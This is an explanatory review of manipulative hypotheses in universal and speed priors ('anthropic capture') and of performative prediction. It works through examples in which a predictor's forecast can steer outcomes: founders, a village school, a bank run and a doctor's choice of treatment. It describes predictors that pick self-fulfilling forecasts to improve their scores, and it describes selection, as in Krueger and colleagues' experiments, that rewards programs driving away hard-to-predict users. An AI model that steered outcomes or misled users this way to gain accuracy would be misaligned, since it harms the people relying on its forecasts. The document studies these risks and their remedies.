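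A speed prior also gives less weight to slow programs. In one version, each doubling of the running time adds a one-bit penalty. Suppose the honest program takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, while the manipulative one simulates a universe for 2³⁰⁰ steps. The manipulative hypothesis is then 260 bits behind on running time alone, far more than any difference in Cohen's table.

But an honest program that ran the whole universe from its beginning would be far too slow as well. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe. The honest programs that met the limit would be shortcuts, such as a good weather model, and the manipulative ones might be too. Kosoy argues that a predictor could reason in general terms about which civilisations are common and what they would want, instead of simulating them. If that took 2⁵⁰ steps, the manipulative hypothesis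 would be only ten bits behind on running time. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that such a shortcut exists and asks whether the predictor would still have to simulate the aliens.

Christiano conceded that the true universal prior might become harmless once it had enough real data, because some data may be much easier to predict with an exact simulation of history, and exact simulations may take too much computation even for the agents. This wouldn't help a predictor that can only reason about the prior from outside, because it couldn't determine whether a simulated history was exact.

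Another commenter on Wyeth's post proposes using only programs below a certain length and running time. A theorem then guarantees that the predictor's total log loss, however long it runs, exceeds that of any program in the set by at most that program's description length in bits. But if the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows 1,000 bits of extra loss. The lie about the river adds about 2.5 bits on average, so the bound allows nearly 400 such lies. As someone replied, manipulative hypotheses also predict very well on average, and they can select when to be wrong.

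A reviewer of Xu's post was more reassured by a similar theorem. With enough data, the ideal predictor does as well as the best program in any computable world, so manipulative agents can't influence it for long without losing their weight. The theorem doesn't hold if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its answers. The reviewer therefore expected the problem to go away once researchers had a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict. But nobody can calculate how much data is enough, and the agents might need to lie only once, about something important.

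### Can agents influence a prior they cannot calculate?

No computer can calculate the universal prior, and nostalgebraist thinks this defeats the usual version of the argument. The agents can influence the universal prior, but they exist inside a program, so they can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. They can only study people who use some practical substitute. Those people want answers in a reasonable time, so their substitute would favour fast programs. A program that simulates the agents' whole universe is slow, so the agents can't influence the substitute.

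The agents' simulation must also contain a copy of their own universe, because that universe is one of the hypotheses in the predictor they are studying. The copy runs more slowly than the original because the computer must also simulate many irrelevant galaxies. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when someone reads the agents' output, that moment may be far in their own past. They could instead guess what will happen, but they would have to guess which answer they wanted in a world they had not yet simulated, perhaps over an extremely long period.

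A commenter replied that people often influence a system without being able to copy it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what makes officials trust an expert, and where the other nine are weak, without a copy of the government or the other experts. Someone else objected that the other nine can do this too, so each expert has to reason about what all the others will try. The first commenter saw no problem with that, because an expert can still play such a game well.

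Whether the agents can succeed depends on how good an approximation of the predictor they need. nostalgebraist compares the problem to airflow around a wing. A very thin layer of air next to the wing behaves differently from the rest, and an engineer who leaves it out will be badly wrong about the whole flow. Similarly, small errors about the predictor might ruin the agents' plan, especially if the predictor contains other agents who are also approximating it.

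The commenter preferred to compare the agents with a chess program. To choose a move, the program has to look at its opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It can't follow every line to the end, but it plays quite well even if it treats all the later moves as random. The commenter thought the agents could probably simplify in a similar way, but wasn't extremely confident. People on both sides of the discussion said they would need a mathematical model to take it further.

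Kosoy expects the danger to extend beyond the universal prior and says it could also affect speed priors and neural networks. Some researchers use the term "anthropic capture" for cases where a system concludes that it is probably in a simulation and starts to predict what the simulators want. A weak predictor might be safe because it can't work out what they want, but Kosoy warns against relying on this weakness, which would disappear as predictors improved.

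### What carries over to trained networks

Training a modern AI system adjusts the numbers in a neural network until its outputs fit the data. The system doesn't keep a list of programs and their weights. Some researchers expect that a network with the lowest possible prediction error would have to do something like Bayesian inference with the universal prior, in which case it could have the same problem. Real networks are far from that limit.

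One participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post thinks the original argument is sound but irrelevant to real AI. It applies to a system with a separate component that estimates which universe it is in, and whose answer the rest of the system accepts. A language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, probably wouldn't accept such an answer uncritically. It could notice that manipulators were behind some of its hypotheses and ignore those hypotheses, as people do. A difficulty with this kind of answer, raised by a commenter on Wyeth's later post, is that a system has to make decisions using its beliefs about the world, and a manipulative hypothesis would look to it like any other belief.

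A commenter on Xu's post argues that a predictor wastes computing power if it finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself, because it could have used that power to think in the smarter way directly. The commenter concludes that a well-designed system should avoid being much weaker than the agents in its hypotheses. Kosoy replied that a predictor can reason about smart agents without running them, so taking them into account need not be wasteful.

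In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced systems that learn to imitate would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the system.

No experiment has shown a manipulative hypothesis of this kind in a trained system. The debate has also moved slowly. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index by abramdemski last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts, the newest of which is Wyeth's from 2025.

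A designer could try making the predictor refuse to answer when its hypotheses disagree. The general would then have to decide for herself, but she would know that something was wrong. This works only if the honest hypothesis has enough weight for the predictor to detect the disagreement. If the manipulative hypothesis is 30 bits shorter, the honest one has about a billionth of its weight. A predictor that stopped for disagreements that small would hardly ever answer. Kosoy hopes to reduce the gap by using hypotheses that describe only the physical world, with no separate rule for what the predictor sees, so that the agents can't gain from shorter directions. In a reply, another commenter doubted that this alone would bring the gap below 30 bits.

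Most of these arguments depend mainly on how long the manipulative hypothesis is compared with the honest one, given that the query is important. Cohen first estimated that it was 66 bits longer, Christiano expects it to be shorter, and Wyeth thinks the two are probably fairly close in length.

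## What changes when a prediction helps to bring about its own outcome?

The general's forecast had no effect on the ice, so a hypothesis that gave a false forecast about the river would usually lose some of its weight. A self-referential query, such as the one about the petrol stations, removes that protection, because a shortage caused by the forecast still counts as evidence for any hypothesis that predicted it.

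Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases where an announced forecast changes the distribution of outcomes. A forecast that nobody reads changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, is a little too broad in saying that this happens whenever a prediction concerns people. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) mentions the property company Zillow, whose estimates of house prices affect what houses sell for, and predictions of how ill a patient is, which affect the treatment and so the patient's chance of survival.

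### The reaction function

Suppose a traffic service announces the probability p that the coast road will jam on Saturday. The higher the figure, the more drivers choose another route, and the probability of a jam becomes

g(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

Announcing 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.18. Announcing 0.1 draws drivers on to the road and raises it to 0.82. Only 0.5 is correct, because g(0.5) = 0.5.

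The reaction function g maps an announced probability to the probability that holds after the announcement. A fixed point is an announced probability p that is correct once people have heard it, so g(p) = p.

The function describes what an announcement causes, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. A service that announces 0.9 has probably received reports of a crash, so jams may be common on days with high forecasts even though each forecast keeps some drivers away. To find g(0.9), we imagine setting the announcement to 0.9 from outside and leaving everything else about that Saturday as it was. Researchers call this an intervention and write it do(announcement = 0.9).

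When a higher forecast always makes the event less likely, as with the traffic jam, there can be only one fixed point. In the petrol example, a higher forecast makes the event more likely, so 5% and 95% might both be fixed points. This requires feedback strong enough that raising the forecast from 5% to 95% raises the probability of the event by the same 90 percentage points.

### Why a correct public forecast can exist

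In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never produce reliable economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people believe it.

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered price forecasts and distinguished private predictions, which have no effect, from public ones. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can lead voters to join the likely winner or help the underdog. Both papers showed that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it, as long as the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a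 sudden jump in the outcome.

In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the proof with a drawing. It shows a square with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0, the reaction curve can't lie below the diagonal, because no probability is below 0. At a forecast of 1, it can't lie above the diagonal, because no probability is above 1. A continuous curve from the left edge to the right must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. For forecasts made up of many numbers, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from the space of these forecasts into itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

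The theorem doesn't give a way to find the correct forecast, and it fails when people react abruptly, for instance if the police close the coast road whenever the forecast is above 50%. Using a model of markets under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that most self-defeating public predictions leave at least one correct forecast available.

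The theorem's guarantee of at least one correct forecast is not very reassuring to someone worried about manipulation, because there may be several and the theorem provides no basis for choosing which one to announce.

### Retraining until the forecast holds

Forecasters rarely know the reaction function, but they can announce a forecast, see what happens, fit their model to the new data and try again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when this works. In one of its examples, a bank charges a loan applicant more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the bank's next set of data partly reflects its own model.

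A forecaster might want a predictor that is performatively stable or one that is performatively optimal. A performatively stable predictor has the lowest loss of any predictor on the data that its own release produces, so retraining on those data returns the same predictor. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that its own release would produce.

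These can differ, as they show with a biased coin. Its chance of heads depends partly on a visible feature, such as its colour, and partly on the forecast. Suppose that red coins land heads with probability

0.7 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5)

and that blue coins do the same for tails. The stable forecast for a red coin is 0.75, which is exactly right once someone has announced it. The optimal forecast, if one measures loss by squared error, is about 0.83. That forecast is wrong, because the true probability is then only 0.77, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the coin easier to predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes accuracy in such settings as potentially "a paradoxical notion".

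Perdomo and colleagues then proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable predictor if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the predictor's settings. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if εβ/γ is below 1.

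For a forecast of a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal. The condition is then met if a ten-point change in the announcement always changes the probability of the outcome by less than ten points. The traffic forecast meets it. If a service first announces 0.9, and each week after that announces the previous week's actual probability, its next three announcements will be 0.18, 0.76 and 0.30. After ten weeks, its announcement will be within 0.05 of the correct figure.

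Retraining can fail if any of the assumptions does not hold. In the simplest case, the event is certain when the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants change things like their number of credit lines to look safer. They used real credit data but invented the applicants' reactions. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly.

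Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the same condition guarantees exactly one fixed point: any change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than a fixed fraction, below one, of that change. When feedback is this weak, nobody can choose among several correct forecasts.

### Calibrated however people react

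Many real decisions break the condition because they use thresholds. School counsellors, for example, may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can change the outcome a lot.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that thresholds needn't prevent accurate forecasting. His method efficiently finds calibrated predictions for any reaction function, as long as the outcomes lie within a bounded range. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The method starts with an algorithm that stays calibrated even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One such algorithm uses its errors on similar past forecasts to pick, where possible, a new forecast at which the overestimates and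 underestimates balance. After n rounds, the final predictor makes each prediction with a rule chosen at random from the n rules the algorithm has used. Its error typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary machine learning, where predictions don't affect the data.

The random choice is necessary because sometimes no single forecast is correct. Suppose an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. Any single number is then wrong by one point. But a predictor that picks at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is correct on average, and as the two numbers get closer, it passes almost any calibration test.

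That predictor is also about as inaccurate as a predictor can be in this world. Its average squared error is about 0.25. If a predictor always announced zero instead, the event would happen only one time in a hundred, and the error would be 0.01. Perdomo points out that someone who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence. A record that looks good on self-referential queries therefore doesn't show that the predictor had no effect on the results.

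### The founder's three correct answers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, works through a case with several fixed points. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money arrives. Heitzig gives the reaction function a formula, which simplifies to

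g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so all three are fixed points.

| Probability the oracle announces | Probability of success that then holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

The fixed point at 0.8 is unstable. The slope of g there is about 1.17, so a small error grows each time the oracle corrects its forecast. If the oracle announces 0.79, the true probability is slightly lower, and repeated corrections lower the forecast to 0.1. If the oracle starts at 0.81, repeated corrections raise the forecast to 0.9. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are about 0.49 and 0.79, so small errors there shrink.

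Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, because readers can rely on a number that is still right after its announcement. By that standard, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally honest, although the founder probably fails after hearing 0.1 and probably succeeds after hearing 0.9.

Accuracy can't decide between them either. If the oracle announces 0.9, the expected log loss is

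−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

If it announces 0.1, the result is the same with success and failure swapped. The fixed point at 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.72 bits, which fits the remark in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that the usual scoring rules favour more extreme probabilities. A preference for accuracy would therefore rule out 0.8 but would not settle the choice that matters to the founder.

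Retraining does pick one of the three numbers, but which one depends on where it starts. Heitzig supposes that the startup's chance would be 0.4 without any answer from the oracle. Announcing that figure changes the chance to 0.31, and repeating the process gives 0.23, then 0.17, and eventually 0.1. If the chance had started at 0.85, the same procedure would have ended at 0.9. Heitzig concludes that an oracle which picks any of the three numbers is making a decision about the founder's life that she didn't ask it to make. He proposes that it instead use a fixed rule to report a set of probabilities.

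### A lie that comes true

Heitzig is concerned about an oracle that makes the choice itself. In a Bayesian predictor, the choice can also depend on which hypotheses have the most weight. The calculation below uses his reaction function but is otherwise not from his paper.

Suppose a predictor advises a long series of similar founders and has just two hypotheses. The optimistic one always gives success a probability of 0.9 and has weight 1 − w. The pessimistic one always gives 0.1, because the agents it describes want these companies to fail, and has weight w. The predictor announces the average:

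p = 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.1 × w = 0.9 − 0.8w

The general received the same forecast about the river, but here the forecast affects the result. Each success multiplies the weight of the optimistic hypothesis relative to the other by nine, and each failure divides it by nine. On average, the evidence favours the pessimistic hypothesis whenever the chance of success is below one half. With Heitzig's function, the chance is below one half when the announcement is below about 0.57, or equivalently when w is above about 0.42.

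| Weight of the pessimistic hypothesis | Announcement | Chance of success | Average gain per founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 2.0 bits to the optimistic hypothesis |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.8 bits to the optimistic hypothesis |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.5 bits to the pessimistic hypothesis |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.6 bits to the pessimistic hypothesis |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 2.3 bits to the pessimistic hypothesis |

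If every founder had a 90% chance of success whatever the predictor announced, the pessimistic hypothesis would lose about 2.54 bits per founder on average, just as the lie about the river did, and would be beaten in the long run whatever its starting weight. When the announcement affects the founder's chance, either hypothesis can win. If they start with equal weights, the first founder hears 0.5 and has a 42% chance. If she fails, the second founder hears 0.18 and has a 14% chance, but if she succeeds, the second founder hears 0.82 and has an 82% chance. Eventually one hypothesis takes nearly all the weight, and the pessimistic one does so about six times in ten.

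After that, founders hear that they have a 10% chance of succeeding, and nine out of ten of them fail. Anyone who checks the results will find the forecasts well calibrated. The earlier precaution of dividing a large decision into small ones and learning from each result doesn't help, because the results support the hypothesis that is causing the harm.

A hypothesis isn't penalized for a manipulative prediction that brings about its own outcome. Once the forecast has settled at 0.1, for example, a hypothesis can give 0.1 without penalty, so its agents don't have to save the manipulation for an important decision.

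### A rival that understands the feedback

Both hypotheses in that example are crude, since neither depends on what the predictor announces. A third hypothesis could give the correct probability, g(p), for every announcement p. It would outperform the other two whenever the announcement was away from a fixed point. For example, when the announcement is 0.5, the third hypothesis loses 0.98 bits on average, compared with 1.47 for the pessimistic hypothesis and 2.00 for the optimistic one.

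The hypothesis that models founders' reactions loses its advantage as the forecast settles toward 0.1. At an announcement of 0.18, it beats the pessimistic hypothesis by only about a hundredth of a bit per founder, and at 0.1 the two make the same prediction. It also has a longer description because it has to include the reaction function. If that puts it ten bits behind at the start, it may never catch up unless founders react differently from one another or something pushes the announcement away from 0.1 again.

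Giving this better hypothesis most of the weight doesn't settle the matter either. If it had all the weight, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would still all be correct, and the predictor would need some other rule to choose. Now suppose it has 99% of the weight and the pessimistic hypothesis has 1%. Because the better hypothesis gives a different answer for each announcement, the predictor has to look for an announcement that equals its own average:

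p = 0.99 × g(p) + 0.01 × 0.1

Only 0.1 solves this equation. If the predictor tries 0.9, its average comes to 0.892. If it tries 0.892, the founder's chances are a little worse and the average falls again, to about 0.886. The corrections continue downward past 0.8 and end at 0.1. There, both hypotheses give 0.1, so the pessimistic one's share stays at 1% and it continues to control the outcome.

In the dam example, a hypothesis with weight w could shift the reported probability by at most w, provided the other hypotheses kept giving the same answer. Here their answers change with the announced probability, so a hypothesis with 1% of the weight moves that probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The same 1% would have changed the general's forecast by less than one percentage point.

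This lowers the threshold that Christiano and Cohen were arguing about. With Heitzig's function, the manipulative hypothesis needs only about 0.6% of the weight to succeed, so it could be seven bits longer than the honest one. If it is 66 bits longer, as Cohen first estimated, it would still fail.

The threshold is so low partly because Heitzig put two of his fixed points close together, at 0.8 and 0.9. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A hypothesis that always gave 0.9 would need about 9% of the weight before a probable run became the only self-consistent forecast. Heitzig and Oesterheld and colleagues invented their curves for illustration, so the percentages don't apply to real startups or banks.

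Weaker feedback restores most of the protection. If a ten-point rise in the announced probability never raises the event's actual probability by more than five points, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and a hypothesis with 1% of the weight always moves it by less than two points.

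## Can a predictor steer outcomes with no manipulative hypothesis inside it?

In the founders' example, the pessimistic hypothesis described agents who wanted the companies to fail. A predictor can do similar damage without any such hypothesis if it chooses its answers based on the score they will get, or if its developers keep whichever version scored best.

Suppose a village asks a trusted predictor whether its only school will still be open in five years. After any forecast above 50%, enough young families stay to give the school a 70% chance. After any lower forecast, some of them leave and the chance drops to 5%. Both 70% and 5% are fixed points, so either forecast would be accurate if the predictor announced it.

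| Announcement | Chance that the school stays open | Expected log loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.88 bits | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0.05 |

The pessimistic forecast scores much better because it makes the result nearly certain. A predictor that picks the forecast with the best expected score will therefore announce 5%, and the school will probably close. This doesn't require any preference for closure. If announcing an optimistic forecast would have given the school a 99% chance of staying open, the same predictor would have announced 99%.

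Whether a real predictor would behave like this depends on how it produces its answers. A score-maximiser predicts the result of each possible announcement, then picks the one that should score best. Heitzig points out that such a predictor can lower its loss by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. Selection after release can have the same effect even if no predictor makes that calculation. If developers try several versions in many villages and keep the one with the best record, they will tend to keep one whose forecasts lead to schools closing.

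A predictor that only reports its posterior doesn't compare the scores of different announcements. It might still announce 5%, because that is a correct answer, but the better score wouldn't be the reason. Only its hypotheses or the rule it uses to choose among fixed points could push it towards closing schools in general.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Log loss and squared error are both proper when the forecast has no effect on the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show what goes wrong when it does have an effect. If g is the reaction function, the expected squared error of an announcement p has two parts:

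(p − g(p))² + g(p) × (1 − g(p))

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and is largest when the event's probability is 50%. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first part, because the forecast doesn't change the weather. A forecaster with influence can also reduce the second part by making the event more certain, and this reduction may outweigh a small error in the forecast.

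Oesterheld and colleagues show that it nearly always is. For squared error, the best announcement strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − g(p) = g′(p) × (p − 0.5)

Here g′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how many points the probability moves for each point the announcement changes. The left side is the error, which is zero only if the slope is zero or the announcement is exactly 50%. In the earlier example of the red coin, the slope is 0.2 and the best announcement is about 0.83, so the error is 0.2 × (0.83 − 0.5), or about 0.07. In the village, the reaction function is flat except for the jump at 50%, so the best-scoring answer is both accurate and harmful.

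Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. If someone picks a smooth reaction function at random, the best announcement between 0 and 1 will almost surely not be a fixed point. This can happen even when feedback is so weak that there is only one fixed point.

### How large the errors are

Let g(p) be the event's probability after a forecast of p is announced. When forecasts are scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most the steepest slope of g multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. If a ten-point change in the forecast never moves the probability by more than two points, this error is at most ten points. It reaches that limit when g(p) = 0.7 + 0.2p. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability, is 87.5%, but the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes the true probability 90%.

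Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared error. For yes-or-no questions with straight-line reaction functions, the largest error matched the limit up to a slope of 0.5, where it reached 25 points. At steeper slopes the largest error shrank, because nearly any forecast then comes close to making itself true.

They also generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes, and dropped 52 of them because the calculation took more than two minutes. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones. The average error was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138 and a quarter were below 0.042. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. The size of these errors depended more on where the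 fixed point lay than on how strongly the forecast affected the outcome. The results show that a score-maximiser can be badly wrong even in a world that wasn't specially designed, though random equations don't show how large the errors would be in a real town or market.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found other proper scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes, given a limit on how strongly announcements affect the outcome. But these rules penalize misreports much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Suppose that changing the announced probability by one point shifts the true probability by at most half a point, and the user wants errors of less than one point. Under their exponential rule, a small misreport near two thirds would be penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. An AI system trained on this rule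 might become much worse at forecasting events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a tight limit on errors has this kind of imbalance, and that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

Boeken and colleagues instead propose scoring only the first part of the squared error, so that the forecaster gains nothing from making the event more certain. This requires an estimate of the true probability. If n comparable events received the forecast p, and a share m of them happened, the estimated penalty is

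(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the error that chance alone would add. A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates are right on average, even with only two events. With this penalty, 70% and 5% would be equally good answers for the village, so the predictor would have no reason to prefer either closing the school or saving it. However, the method needs at least two comparable events, and the village has only one school.

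### Treating the outcome as given

The incentive to steer also disappears if a forecaster treats the probability of the event as given while choosing what to announce. Retraining works this way, because each new forecast only has to fit the data the previous one produced. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other methods lead to fixed points or come close.

One approach is no-regret learning, where a forecaster's regret is the average amount by which its score falls short of the best alternative in hindsight. In the paper's setting, regret shrinks towards zero exactly when the average prediction error does. Another is a prediction market, where traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has only a small share of the market, none can move the price enough to affect the event much, so each does best by taking the event's probability as given when betting.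 The price then settles near a fixed point.

With these methods, as in the founder's case, the fixed point reached depends on accidents such as the starting forecast, rather than being chosen for its score. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer than having a capable system optimise the choice. However, a low first forecast could still lead to the school closing.

### Selection after release

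*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection can produce steering in programs that train only on their current error. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. For instance, a news site's recommender can become more accurate by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict, as well as by predicting clicks better. The paper calls the incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learning method ignores it.

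In the simplest test, a program forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the forecast for one of them is above 0.5, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A program can therefore reduce its future error by making a worse forecast now.

Ordinary training, which gradually adjusts a program to reduce its current error, almost never led to this behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often sacrificed accuracy on the present forecast. Each program still trained only on its current error, but the selection step kept the ones that had made their own later forecasts easier.

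They found the same pattern in a game where a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next turn's reward by a whole point. A program that trains only for its current reward ought to defect. Population-based selection often produced programs that cooperated with their future selves, which counts as failure in this test. Q-learning, a training method, sometimes failed even without selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current and previous moves tended to match, so it credited the current move with rewards the previous one had earned.

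Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and their loyalty to the site rose or fell depending on how much they liked that topic. Population-based selection made the recommender's accuracy rise faster, but it also shifted readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. Usually only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only once accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a weak predictor might pass a test that a stronger one would fail. Because the researchers built the shifts in readers into the simulation, the experiment shows only that selection can make such shifts larger.

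Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that makes the future easier then mostly helps the next learner to arrive, so selection no longer favours such learners. This worked well in the two simple tests, apart from some lapses in small populations, but not in the news simulation.

Hudson lists population-based training and economic competition among the ways steering could arise. Competition could produce steering without any training, if customers keep buying forecasts from whichever company has the best record. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data they bring about. A recommender that drove away its unpredictable readers could do very well by that standard, although Krueger and colleagues would call it cheating. Experiments that test large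 language models for self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to find, and most of the evidence still comes from small simulations.

### What past data leave open

Bengio and colleagues avoid this kind of selection by training on a fixed set of data, which the predictor's own forecasts never affected. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that such training gives a model no incentive either to take its own influence into account or to ignore it. Both ways of predicting fit the training data equally well and differ only after the model is released.

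Their example is a model that forecasts a share price one year ahead. If investors trade on its forecasts and the model accounts for this, it may arrive at a fall as a self-consistent forecast, because forecasting a fall leads people to sell, which lowers the price. Another model with an identical track record might not account for the effect of its forecasts at all.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes compare a predictor that maximises its expected score with one that truthfully reports its probabilities. They imagine a question with two self-consistent answers, where announcing an 80% chance of outcome A makes 80% correct and announcing 30% makes 30% correct. The score-maximiser announces 80% because that makes the result more certain, while the truthful predictor needs some other way to choose. The two would give the same answers on past data, because honest forecasts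 score best when they don't influence the outcome.

Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce the truthful predictor. Both predictors have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to work out which report would score best, and this extra step never helps during training. If training favours simpler solutions, it should leave the step out. However, this argument doesn't give a developer a way to check which predictor the training produced.

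Another hope is that the predictor will be myopic, meaning that it considers only the current question. A predictor that isn't myopic might try to influence which questions people ask next. If it maximises total accuracy over its lifetime, it benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, and if it minimises total inaccuracy, it benefits when people stop asking. Rubi and Johannes think myopia may well be the usual result of training, but they know of no way to make it more likely. Myopia also wouldn't be enough. According to Hubinger and colleagues, even a myopic model that maximises accuracy has an incentive to announce a forecast that brings about a stable and likely outcome, so the predictor in the village could cause the school to close even if it considered only one question.

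Myopia could also fail if a predictor takes into account that copies of it reason in the same way. It might give a slightly worse answer that makes its copies' questions easier, because this is a sign that they will do the same for one another. Rubi and Johannes call such a predictor acausal, because it responds to connections between answers even when neither answer causes the other. A predictor that considered only what its own answer causes would have no reason to do this.

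People can refuse to follow a plan that the predictor says will end badly, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that this only rules out outcomes that look bad, and people may not be good at judging complicated futures. Even when everyone can see that an outcome is bad, each person may do best by helping to bring it about. An investor who hears that a share will fall is better off selling, although the selling causes the fall. The young families in the village face the same problem, since none of them wants to be the last to leave.

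Hubinger and colleagues worry that very capable systems might steer towards highly predictable worlds, and note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They extrapolate this from the mathematics of scoring, and assume that the system chooses forecasts for their expected accuracy.

### Two predictors in competition

A forecast usually affects an outcome by changing what someone does. A user can try to avoid this by asking what would happen after each available action, but the predictor can then influence which action the user takes.

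Suppose a doctor asks how likely a patient is to recover with each of two treatments, and will give the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% with treatment A and 25% with treatment B. If the predictor reports both chances accurately, the doctor gives A, and the expected log loss is one bit. If the predictor reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the doctor gives B, and the expected loss is only 0.81 bits. The false forecast for A is never tested, because the patient gets B, for which the forecast was accurate.

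Hudson takes these probabilities from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, who proved that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the user always learns which action is best. Boeken and colleagues describe a way around this: scoring the predictor by how much the user benefits, for example by whether the patient recovers. But the user then has to state exactly what counts as a benefit, which is one of the problems people hoped to avoid by building a system that only predicts.

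Hudson instead uses two or more predictors and scores them jointly:

a predictor's score = its own accuracy − the average accuracy of the others

The scores always add up to zero. If steering the doctor towards B makes the patient's outcome easier to predict, it becomes easier for every predictor, and the gains cancel out.

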